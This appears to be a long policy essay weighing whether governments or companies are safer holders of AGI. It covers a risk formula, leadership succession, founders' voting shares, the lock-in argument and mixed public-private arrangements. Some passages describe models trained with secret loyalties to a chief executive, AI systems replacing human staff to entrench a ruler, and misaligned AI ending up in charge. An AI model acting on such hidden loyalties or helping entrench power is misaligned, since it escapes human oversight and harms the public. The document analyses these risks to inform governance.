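If the state runs the project, the ruler already has the AGI, so the risk is *ba*. If a company runs it, the company's leaders add a risk of *f*, and a would-be autocrat has to commandeer the AGI before he can use it. The total is *f* + *bsa*. (Adding the two slightly overstates the total, because both can't succeed.) The state is the riskier holder only when

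*ba*(1 − *s*) > *f*

The left side is the protection that private ownership provides, which is the chance that a dangerous ruler is in office, would have succeeded with AGI, and can't get it from the company. The right side is the downside of that protection.

Suppose that *b* is 0.10, *a* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.02. State control then carries a risk of 5%. If the government has a 30% chance of commandeering the company's AGI, private control carries a risk of 3.5%. At 60% the two risks are equal. At 80% private control is riskier, at 6%, because the company probably couldn't resist and the public would be at risk from both the company and the government.

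The next table keeps *a* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.02 and changes the type of government.

| Type of government | *b* | *s* | Risk under state control | Risk under private control | The state is riskier if *s* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consolidated democracy | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.0% | 2.2% | Never |
| Democracy starting to backslide | 0.10 | 0.4 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.60 |
| Far into backsliding, courts still independent | 0.30 | 0.6 | 15.0% | 11.0% | 0.87 |
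| Far into backsliding, courts captured | 0.30 | 0.9 | 15.0% | 15.5% | 0.87 |
| Autocracy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 50.0% | 51.0% | 0.96 |

In the consolidated democracy, the company is riskier no matter how well it could resist the government. This holds whenever *b* is below *f*/*a*, which is 4% with these numbers. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project is strongest in such a country. But the country could stop being a consolidated democracy after it has built the project. A government can nationalise a lab later if the danger from companies grows, but a would-be autocrat who inherits a state project won't privatise it. This is a reason to prefer private control even where the state looks slightly safer today.

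Private control helps most in a country where a dangerous leader might well win office but judges can still stop him from seizing a company's AGI. This protection may not last, because a leader who weakens the courts also raises *s*, and once he controls them, AGI is no safer with the company than with the state.

In an autocracy, the ruler already has power, so *a* is instead the chance that AGI lets him keep it for good by removing the insiders who might have replaced him. The choice of holder then changes the total by about one percentage point in 50. The Chinese state probably makes *f* lower than in the United States, because it watches company leaders closely, but that hardly affects the result. Anything that lowered *a*, such as keeping human officers in command of the army, would matter far more than who owned the lab.

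V-Dem's index can't be converted into a value of *b*, but the United States clearly isn't in the first row, and its courts aren't captured. *s* is harder to estimate. In 2026, judges blocked some of the government's pressure on Anthropic, but a president may not need to commandeer a lab that refuses if another signs an agreement, as OpenAI did. If three equally capable labs each independently have a 40% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. That is above the 60% at which private control becomes the riskier choice in a democracy that is starting to backslide.

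The result is even more sensitive to *f*. The 2% used here matches the low end of the AI Futures Project's guess about a chief executive becoming dictator. At the high end, 20%, private control would be riskier in every row of the table. People who disagree about how dangerous chief executives are can therefore get opposite answers from the same formula.

### What the model leaves out

- **Insiders in a state project.** The director of a state project could make its models loyal to himself, which adds a risk to the state's side. If that risk is 1%, the balance in the 5% example tips at *s* = 0.8 instead of 0.6. If it is as high as the risk from a company's leaders, the state is the riskier holder in every case where the company has some chance of resisting.
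- **Several rival firms.** Each extra company is another group of leaders who might try something and, as the three-lab example shows, another place for a ruler to find a willing partner. But rivals can also expose each other's plots. A ruler with one lab's AGI would also face opponents who had AGI from another, so *a* should be lower.
- **Foreign governments.** The model counts only seizures of power at home. Amodei worries about an actor who gains dominant power over the whole world, and a foreign autocracy could do that by stealing the weights or getting to AGI first. If a state project is harder to steal from, or a race between governments is more dangerous than one between companies, the comparison could change either way.
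- **Cooperation between the two.** The model assumes that the company doesn't want the ruler to have its AGI. A chief executive might prefer to help a would-be autocrat win office in return for favours. He would then raise *b* himself, and the ruler would have nothing to commandeer.

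## What happens to control when the leader dies, leaves or is removed?

Every president and chief executive eventually leaves, and a successor gets whatever powers came with the job. This limits how long one leader can abuse an AGI project, but people who trusted the first leader may end up under one they would never have chosen.

Whether frequent changes of leader make the public safer depends on how much harm one leader can do. Suppose, for illustration, that each new leader has a 5% chance of being someone who would use AGI to seize power. If *n* people hold the post in turn, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Over 24 years the United States would have three to six presidents if all finished their terms, which gives a chance of 14% to 26%. For a company run by one founder for all 24 years, the chance would be 5%.

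Replacing leaders often limits the harm a bad one can do, unless he can use AGI to stay for good. In that case, each change of leader is another chance of getting one who never leaves. This favors companies whose founders stay in control for decades, but their advantage is smaller than it seems, because voters can examine a presidential candidate for a year and reject him, while nobody outside a company chooses its founder. A founder's character can also change, and he may behave worse after 24 years in which nobody could overrule him.

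### How long leaders stay

Nobody can be elected US president more than twice. The median chief executive of a large American listed company has been in the job for roughly five years, so ordinary companies change leaders about as often as the country does. Founders stay much longer. Musk has run SpaceX since 2002, during which time four men have been president, and Zuckerberg has run Facebook, now Meta, since 2004.

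A term limit also sets a deadline for a president who wants to keep control of an AGI, and his opponents know the date and can prepare for it, while a founder with a majority of the votes can wait until his systems are good enough. But a term limit restrains only a leader who can't abolish it. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping's more important post, as head of the Communist Party, never had one.

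### When an autocrat goes

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes three things that can happen when the leader of an autocracy loses power. Democratically elected leaders may replace the ruling group, someone from within that group may take over and keep the regime going, or a different group may set up a new autocracy. The data cover 280 autocratic regimes, and about half of the regime changes were from one autocracy to another. A country that gets rid of its dictator therefore often gets a new one, who would inherit any AGI the old one had used to watch his opponents.

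*Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018) found that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis for the regime if he has concentrated great power in his own hands. It also found that party-led regimes don't last as long when power becomes personal. In China, Xi has gathered power from his colleagues. AGI might let him do without more of them, and the Party would then have fewer people able to take over when he died.

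*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes a dilemma that succession creates for kings and other autocrats. If a ruler names nobody, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal, because he can't reward them after his death. If he appoints someone powerful, that person has the means and the motive to overthrow him. The paper argues that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, solves both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and a young heir can wait to inherit.

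The historical record mostly supports them. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* covers 28 states over 800 years. It looks at monarchs who died naturally, because rebellions can kill kings, and counting those deaths would confuse the causes of civil war with its effects. Successions after natural deaths still made civil war substantially more likely, and wars of succession declined drastically once hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* adds that primogeniture was associated with fewer coups and longer reigns in 27 European monarchies. Elected kings and kings' brothers could also be workable successors, since they were usually adults and more ready to fight. Wang (2018) compared more than 1,000 monarchs and found that Chinese emperors lasted longer than European kings, partly because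 looser marriage rules gave them more sons, which reduced palace coups.

An autocrat with AGI would face Kokkonen and Sundell's dilemma when deciding whether to share his passwords. If nobody else has them, the engineers and generals will compete for control when he dies, but an heir who has them can take over early. He could tell the system to obey the heir after his death, but that gives the heir a reason to kill him unless the system can identify the killer.

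A stable succession mainly benefits the ruler and his court. For everyone else, the crisis after a dictator's death is dangerous, but it is also one of the few chances to change the regime.

### Who inherits a founder's votes

A founder's control of a company can also be inherited. His ten-vote shares normally convert to one-vote shares when he sells them, but the company's charter may exempt transfers to family and trusts.

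SpaceX's terms are unusually generous. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a preliminary prospectus for its June 2026 listing, shares keep their ten votes if they pass to family members, to certain trusts, or to others for some kinds of estate or succession planning. The company can issue new ten-vote shares only to Musk, his family and certain permitted entities. Holders of these shares elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any of the shares exist.

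An heir to Musk's shares could sell most of them and still choose most of the board. By the share counts in the prospectus, other people own fewer than 500 million of the ten-vote shares, so the heir would need to keep only slightly more than 500 million, which is less than 4% of the company's roughly 13 billion shares of all kinds. The charter's rule against dismissing Musk names him personally, so it wouldn't protect the heir, but the heir would control the directors who choose the chief executive.

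Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, ask whether investors who think Musk, at 54, is the best possible leader for SpaceX can be sure he still will be at 74 or 84. If he dies or can no longer do the job, they expect control to pass to his heirs or the managers of his trusts, and they note that the prospectus doesn't identify these people. When a US president dies or leaves office early, the vice president takes over, and voters know who that is.

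| Company | If the founder sells his shares | If he dies | Expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | Extra votes disappear | Family or trusts can keep the extra votes | None |
| Meta | Extra votes disappear | Shares go to people or entities he has chosen, who can probably keep the extra votes | None |
| Alphabet | Extra votes disappear | Extra votes disappear, at latest after nine months | None |
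| Anthropic | The founders' joint share keeps its votes | The other founders keep control, unless fewer than three remain | None |

When other Meta insiders sell their ten-vote shares, those shares become one-vote shares, so Zuckerberg's percentage of the total votes rises without his buying anything. Meta tells investors, in risk disclosures that TipRanks reproduces, that his shares will go to "the persons or entities that he has designated". If the ten-vote shares lose their majority of the votes, directors will get staggered three-year terms, and shareholders will be able to dismiss them only for cause. Ordinary shareholders would then be able to outvote the founder's side, but they would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board.

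Alphabet's charter has stricter rules for when a founder dies. A founder can leave his voting power to the other founder for only nine months, after which the shares become ordinary ones.

Some companies adopt a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes on a fixed date. SpaceX has none, so the Council of Institutional Investors asked for one share, one vote within a limited period in a letter to Musk and his board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The council generally recommends seven years, which for SpaceX would mean 2033, unless each class of shareholders votes for an extension. A seven-year clause adopted when Meta went public in 2012 would have ended Zuckerberg's control in 2019. A pension plan proposed a seven-year phase-out at Meta in 2026, and the board opposed it, according to Boardroom Alpha. The proposal couldn't have passed without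 Zuckerberg's votes.

A sunset clause is better than waiting for a founder to die, because it doesn't depend on his health or his choice of heir. But a founder might have AGI well before a seven-year clause took effect. The clause could also remove a founder who was holding back a dangerous model against his investors' wishes.

### The morning after

If the leader of an AGI project dies suddenly, someone has to take over the accounts that control the system, find out what instructions it is following, and have the authority to change them.

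In a US government project, authority passes immediately, because the vice president becomes president. The officials who hold the accounts now take orders from him. He may not know what the system has been told to do, as Truman didn't know about the atomic bomb, but he can order people to tell him.

A president's incapacity is harder to deal with. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare that the president is unable to do his job, and the vice president takes over. If the president says he has recovered, the vice president and a cabinet majority have four days to dispute it. Congress then has up to three weeks to decide, and only a two-thirds vote of both houses keeps him out. Most lawyers think the vice president stays in charge during the dispute, though the wording isn't perfectly clear. Generals could ask their lawyers whose orders to follow,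 but somebody would have to tell an AI army who the president was, and whoever controlled that message could settle the dispute.

A company has no automatic successor, so the board has to choose one. At SpaceX, the remaining directors elected by the ten-vote shares could fill Musk's board seat themselves, and the directors would appoint a chief executive. His trustees would hold the votes needed to replace those directors. Shareholders could challenge the appointment only if the board had broken a rule, and the public couldn't challenge it at all. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint the board, and two attorneys general could object if it broke its agreements with them.

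Company law also doesn't help a company recover a password that only its leader knew. When Gerald Cotten, who ran the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX, died in December 2018, the company said that nobody else could access its customers' money. Investigators later found that most of the missing money had been lost through his fraudulent trading. An AI lab would be unlikely to lose access this way, because several engineers need to use its systems, but its chief executive might have a private copy of the AI with instructions nobody else had read.

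Cotten's death also exposed his fraud. A new leader takes over the files and often has a reason to publish what the last one did. This is probably the main benefit of turnover in both governments and companies. In April 2009, three months into his presidency, Barack Obama released secret legal memos that had approved the Bush administration's brutal interrogation methods. But he secretly continued the collection of phone records, so a successor who finds an abuse useful may continue it and keep it secret.

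Finding a secret loyalty is harder, because the files may not mention it. If the chief executive in Forethought's scenario dies, what his models do next depends on the goals he trained into them. They might have no further purpose and cause no trouble, they might serve a named heir, or they might keep acting on their predictions of what he would have wanted, in which case his death would change very little.

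### Leaders who don't need successors

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible for an institution to pursue one set of goals for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

1. **Recording the goals.** A written constitution can't answer every question its writers didn't foresee. An AI could spend years questioning a leader about hard cases and then store a detailed understanding of what he wants.
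2. **Copying them exactly.** Software can check copies against each other and go with the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of damage, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in different places protects them against fires and earthquakes.
3. **Preventing drift.** An AI that learns from experience might slowly change its values. The institution could regularly reset its systems, and have fresh copies of the original judge any difficult case. To catch a judgement that depended on how somebody presented the evidence, it could tell each copy the facts in a different order.
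4. **Replacing the people.** Loyal AI systems would take over from the soldiers and officials who have brought down past regimes.

Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan's claim that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true because most dictators lose power before they die of old age, but one who dies in office may have a successor with different ideas. AGI would make a ruler harder to overthrow and could keep following his instructions after he dies.

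The leader might at first want only to be safe for a few decades and then find the arrangement easy to extend, so he wouldn't need to plan for a million years from the start. Even fifty years of following his orders after his death would be bad for the people living under the arrangement.

### Objections to lock-in

The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and his colleagues acknowledge this, but think the problem would be easier for a dominant institution, because it could use slow and expensive methods while forbidding competitors from building anything faster. If the problem can't be solved, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so a dictator's plans could fail and the outcome could still be bad.

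They are also less sure about preventing drift than about copying data, and rightly. Majority voting can't catch a misunderstanding that every copy shares, so people might live permanently under a policy that the founder would have hated. An institution that was afraid of changing its mind could refuse to consider new arguments, or even halt technological progress, but one with rivals would risk falling behind.

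The need for dominance is a more practical obstacle. The claim about millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution. Riedel's definition, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, requires a single decision-making body above all others, with values that don't change. Without that dominance, a foreign army or a better-armed competitor could end the institution, as foreign armies ended Hitler's Reich after 12 years.

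People might also not want lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that almost nobody may choose to build something they couldn't later change, and it mostly leaves aside how likely lock-in is. The writer of Cold Takes thinks this century may decide the very long-term future, but his *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but its argument is about machines that don't exist.

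Lock-in could in principle protect regular changes of leader. A country could build AI systems that obey whoever lawfully holds office and refuse to help anyone cancel an election. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in a few ways that people endorse, such as voting. The designers would have to get the definition of a fair election right before locking it in.

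### Are states or companies closer to lock-in?

| What lock-in requires | Company | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control over what the models want | Yes, as far as anyone has it | Only with a company's help, or its own lab |
| No need for human staff | Sooner, because most of the work is on computers | Later, because soldiers and police do physical work |
| Force to stop a rebellion | None of its own | Already has it |
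| Freedom from outside interference | Must obey a government and keep ahead of rivals | No superior at home, but rivals abroad |
| Goals that survive the leader | Possible through shares, trusts and charters | Hard in a democracy, easier in an autocracy |

A company is closer than a government to meeting the technical conditions for control that outlasts its leader. Its leader can shape the models directly, and the law already lets him pass control to people he picks, in a corporation that can exist indefinitely. But the company needs a government to leave it alone for years while it acquires the means to defend itself.

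States are closer than companies to meeting the two hardest conditions, which are having force and having no superior. Among states, an autocracy that commands its AI labs is closest, because its ruler does not have to cancel an election to stay in power and few courts could stop him from changing a model's instructions. China's government could probably take over a lab at any time, but its labs trail the American ones and it faces a rival superpower, so it is far from the dominance the argument assumes. A US president would first have to get around the term limit, and while elections still worked, his successor could order the project to remove his instructions from the model.

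## Do mixed public and private arrangements keep the checks of both?

A company has to obey its government, and a government needs a company's engineers, so an AGI project may well end up belonging partly to each. Such a project might be held in check by shareholders, rivals and judges as well as by voters and Congress, but it could also escape most of them. The company could refuse to answer questions because the work was classified, and the government could refuse because the records belonged to a private firm.

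Each form of soft nationalisation, meaning government direction without full ownership, adds some checks and weakens others. Much depends on whether the overseers gain when the project succeeds, because a regulator that owns shares in a company, for example, can lose money by punishing it.

### The government as a shareholder

Recent American deals are modeled on the one with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took a 9.9% stake in return for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026) describes the stake as passive, with no seat on the board, and values it at about $28.5 billion at the end of October 2026. The government has since taken stakes in dozens of other public companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless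 board led Intel to give* (2026).

Intel had little choice about giving the U.S. government a stake. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, reports that Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign on 7 August, Commerce proposed swapping the grants for shares on 18 August, and Intel signed four days later. A shareholder's lawsuit quotes Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce lawyer warned that if the board refused, there could be consequences he couldn't predict. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that a judge will hear the case on 10 December. The public has these details because Intel's shareholders could sue, so in this case a check on private companies exposed the government's conduct.

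The deal weakened the other shareholders' power over the board. Commerce must generally vote as the board recommends, with exceptions for matters such as those that could endanger the funding agreement or Intel's relations with Washington. If 9.9% of the votes automatically go to the board, shareholders who want to replace it need more than 55% of the rest (50 ÷ 90.1). Commerce also decides which advanced chips American companies may export, and it now owns part of a company those decisions affect.

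Officials can influence who runs a company without owning shares in it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, less than two weeks after its board forced him out. Kasanmascheff reports that Nvidia credited senior officials with reassuring the board that he posed no risk to national security.

A golden share gives a government vetoes over a company but little financial interest in it. In June 2025 Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that the American government got a golden share. The company can't move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production abroad or close certain plants without the government's consent. The charter gives these vetoes to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop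 processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary said Trump would use the veto.

A golden share in an AGI company could let its holder veto the release of a model, the sale of its weights or a change in control of the company. The holder could block the founders' decisions but couldn't give them orders, which is an advantage over ownership. However, a president could trade his consent for favors, for example by blocking a profitable release until the company gave his staff private access to something better. A court or a bipartisan commission would be a safer holder than the president.

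There was also reported talk in 2026 of a 5% federal stake in OpenAI. The stake would give the government hardly any control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and a 5% shareholder couldn't replace them. But if OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the government's stake would be worth $50 billion, and the officials who regulate OpenAI's rivals would have a financial reason to favour OpenAI.

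### Who would vote the public's shares?

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the big AI companies, paid in voting shares, which would give the government real voting power. The proposal isn't law, and its effect would depend heavily on how many votes each new share carried.

If Meta issued enough new shares to give the government half of the company, the government's power would depend on how many votes each new share carried. With one vote per share, Mark Zuckerberg's votes would fall from about 60% of the total to 41%. He would lose his majority but still have more votes than the government, which would have 32%. Everybody else would have 27%. With ten votes per share, the government would have 82%. At SpaceX, one-vote shares would leave Elon Musk with roughly 70% of the votes, so he would keep control even if the government owned half of the company.

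Somebody also has to decide how the public's shares vote. If the treasury secretary decides, the president gets the votes, and in the one-vote version he and Zuckerberg could together outvote everyone else by almost three to one. The company would lose much of the independence from the government that let Anthropic sue the Pentagon. Half of the profits would go to the Treasury, so Congress would find it expensive to slow the company down.

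Norway's oil fund avoids part of this problem by investing only abroad, so the Norwegian government doesn't regulate the companies it owns shares in. The fund also publishes how it will vote five days before a company's annual meeting. An American fund that held shares in American AI companies couldn't invest only abroad, but it could publish its votes in advance, and Congress could give the votes to trustees whom the president couldn't dismiss. Two Carnegie Endowment researchers quoted by the Los Angeles Times warn that without rules like these, an American sovereign wealth fund could become a way to reward the president's friends and coerce political support.

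### The White House accord

The arrangement that now covers most of the leading American labs involves no shares. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers:

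1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, for dangers such as biological threats and hacking.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board, which hears from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. The companies and the White House agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire the auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim" for their board committees to meet.

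An outside safety auditor is a real addition at companies that have never had one. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. The companies' board committees have a similar weakness, because at SpaceX or Meta the founder has enough votes to replace every director on them.

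The listed controls also don't cover the abuses that Forethought describes. An auditor could confirm that a model won't help make a chemical weapon and still not check whether the chief executive has a copy that keeps no logs.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October, is responsible for the government's side of the accord. Four of his appointees lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who defended removing job protections from senior civil servants. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

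Clayton said in October that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was discussing Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. The task force is considering making reports of such incidents mandatory. But its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, and Michael's department and the intelligence agencies are also customers of the companies they are supposed to police.

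The Justice Department has the same double role. In the autumn it set up its own task force to protect American leadership in AI and to coordinate prosecutions. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case, and again before they bring charges. This is a sensible way to stop two offices from pursuing the same company, but it also gives political appointees time to stop a case against a company the president likes.

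Congress could put the accord's promises into law. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include outside evaluation and stronger company governance. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new Democratic majorities are likely to investigate the AI companies. Those investigators would be less likely than the task force to gain from the companies' success, though some will want campaign donations.

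### Tests that can stop a release

A stronger arrangement would leave the companies private and make them pass a test before releasing a model. In June Trump ordered a voluntary version, in which officials can examine the most advanced models before release. Amodei wants a compulsory one, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government licensed and inspected. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. He wants the law to confine this power to the four risks and to protect companies from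 political favouritism.

This keeps most of the existing checks. The company could still sue, its rivals would still compete, and the regulator would have no share of the profits. The weak point is the official who signs the decision. Michael's memo on Anthropic justified a punishment by describing a security risk, and a president who wanted to hurt a company could ask his regulator for a memo about cyberattacks. The company would need to be able to see the test results and appeal quickly to a judge, since a leading lab could lose its lead after a delay of even a few months.

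Like the OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release, this power wouldn't apply to a model that the company keeps for itself. Amodei's four risks don't include a seizure of power by the company's own executives or by the government, though he worries in the same essay that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI. His testing plan addresses that danger only indirectly, if a model that can run a coup also scores high on hacking.

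### A project shared with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States build advanced AI jointly with its allies and private companies. He ranks this joint project, a private project and a purely national one from best (1) to worst (3) on seven properties.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
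| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Adding up the ranks, which Belfield doesn't do, gives the allied project 10 and the other two 16 each. He ranks the national project last on misuse because he thinks it would concentrate power and could undermine democracy. These are one researcher's judgements, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not resolve it.

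Belfield's allied project would resemble the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries helped to pay for the aircraft and their companies made parts of it. The project would start with one training run on a jointly funded cluster of chips and grow if that went well. The data centres would be in the United States, and American agencies would run their security. Allies and companies would probably have no vote, but Washington would consult them, and they could leave if they disagreed. Belfield uses Hirschman's terms for these two checks, voice and exit.

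The design's best feature as a check is that secrecy would be harder, because several governments and their parliaments would want to know what they were paying for. A president who wanted to use the project's AI to spy on his opponents would have to hide the spying from foreign partners who had no stake in his re-election.

The allies' option to leave would restrain Washington less as the project grew. Early on, allies could withhold things Washington needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Later, the project would already have its chips, and the weights would be on American soil. Belfield notes that the East Asian allies also rely on American protection against China. Washington could expel an ally more easily than an ally could restrain Washington. Turkey helped to pay for the F-35 and made more than 900 of its parts, but the United States removed it from the programme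 in 2019 because it had bought a Russian air defence system.

The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945. A year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement, because it was secret. Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

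A later stage of Belfield's plan would also leave no rival to check the project's models, as any merger of the labs would. Once the project was going well, chipmakers could sell their best chips mainly or only to it, and private developers would have to join it or build smaller models.

### One national project with safeguards inside it

Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a single project under direct government control safer. Besides the board with legal power to forbid a training run, she would give junior staff the power to stop one. An engineer who saw signs of danger would contact a designated person, who would halt the run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line.

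Staff could also formally object to a decision anonymously. A representative would argue their case before a panel, a procedure she borrows from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A separate team, with no part in deciding whether to go ahead, would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each stage.

She points out that a government project could keep to its limits more easily than competing companies can, because it wouldn't lose customers to a less careful rival. But everyone in this design ultimately works for the same employer. She suggests choosing the board the way Congress arranged for nuclear safety, where the president nominates members, the Senate approves them, and rules limit how many can come from one party. Those rules are weaker than they look, since Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025 without giving a reason.

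| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Check it adds | Check it weakens | Does the checker gain from the project's success? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive stake | Intel has one; talk only at OpenAI | Very little | Shareholders' power over the board | Yes, as an owner |
| Golden share | US Steel has one | A veto over named decisions | The company's freedom to defy the president | Politically, more than financially |
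| Sanders's tax in shares | Proposal | A large vote against the founder | The company's independence from the government | Yes, it gets half the profits |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | An auditor and a board committee | Perhaps pressure for a binding law | Yes, if the company pays the auditor |
| Compulsory testing | Proposal; voluntary version exists | An outside tester and a regulator | The company's independence, if officials abuse the power | Not unless the government also buys the model |
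| Allied partnership | Proposal | Foreign partners who can object or leave | Rival labs | Yes, partners share the benefits |
| National project with a board | Proposal | A board, inspectors and staff who can stop a run | Rival labs, and lawsuits by the company | The president does; the board has less reason to |

### State secrecy and private owners

A mixed project would be most dangerous if it combined the state's force and secrecy with private ownership, and voters could not see or change what it did. Two gaps in American disclosure law already make part of this possible.

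Freedom of information law covers agencies, and a company doesn't become an agency by taking public money. In the 1970s a group of doctors wanted the data from a diabetes study that had linked some common drugs to deaths from heart disease. The government had paid the researchers about $15 million and had the right to demand the data, but never had. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the data weren't agency records, so the doctors couldn't get them. Congress has since extended the law to records that a contractor stores for an agency. But the public usually couldn't get a lab's own logs of who used its model for a ministry unless an agency had obtained them, and the agency could choose not to.

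The second gap is in section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act. Listed companies must keep accurate books and proper controls over their money. Since 1977 this section has excused a company from both duties when it cooperates with a national security agency on the written order of the agency's head, issued with the president's authority. The order must state the facts that justify it and lapses after a year unless renewed. Every October the agency sends a summary to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

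The exemption doesn't let a company defraud its investors, and Congress receives some information. But a lab could record a huge training run under a heading as vague as "expediting production", and its shareholders would have no way to tell. In 2006 George W. Bush delegated his authority over these orders to the director of national intelligence. Unless a later president has withdrawn it, that authority now belongs to the current director, Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission who also leads the Super Intelligence Force.

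Courts can fail in the same circumstances. After the press revealed that phone companies had helped the National Security Agency spy without warrants, customers sued AT&T and others, as in principle they could sue any private business. In 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity, and a judge dismissed the cases the next year.

The English East India Company, which Amodei mentions as a company that took on some features of a state, shows how bad a mix of public and private power can get. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 as a trading monopoly. By 1765 it had beaten the rulers of Bengal in war, and that year the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there. It had soldiers in India as well as shareholders in London, and the Indians it taxed had no vote in either the company or Parliament.

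The East India Company's shareholders had votes, but they mostly wanted dividends. A famine began in Bengal in 1769, and Warren Hastings, the company's governor there, later estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. He also reported that tax collections in 1771 were higher than in 1768, before the famine.

Parliament wasn't neutral, because from 1767 the East India Company paid the government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. When the company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, the government lent it £1.4 million and imposed some rules. In 1784 Parliament went further and created a Board of Control, of ministers and other senior figures, to supervise the company's rule in India.

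The British government's Board of Control supervised the East India Company, but it also added secrecy. The Board could send orders about war and diplomacy through a Secret Committee of no more than three directors, who swore not to tell their colleagues. Ministers used this channel in the First Afghan War, which began in 1838 and cost Indian taxpayers many millions of pounds. They then gave Parliament edited copies of the dispatches, which made the war look better justified. Since 1833 the company's shareholders had been guaranteed a dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes, so they had little reason to ask how it governed.

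Some checks did work. Parliament had to renew the East India Company's charter every 20 years, and used those occasions to take away its trading monopolies. But the arrangement lasted until the Crown took over India after the rebellion of 1857, and the takeover didn't give Indians a vote either.

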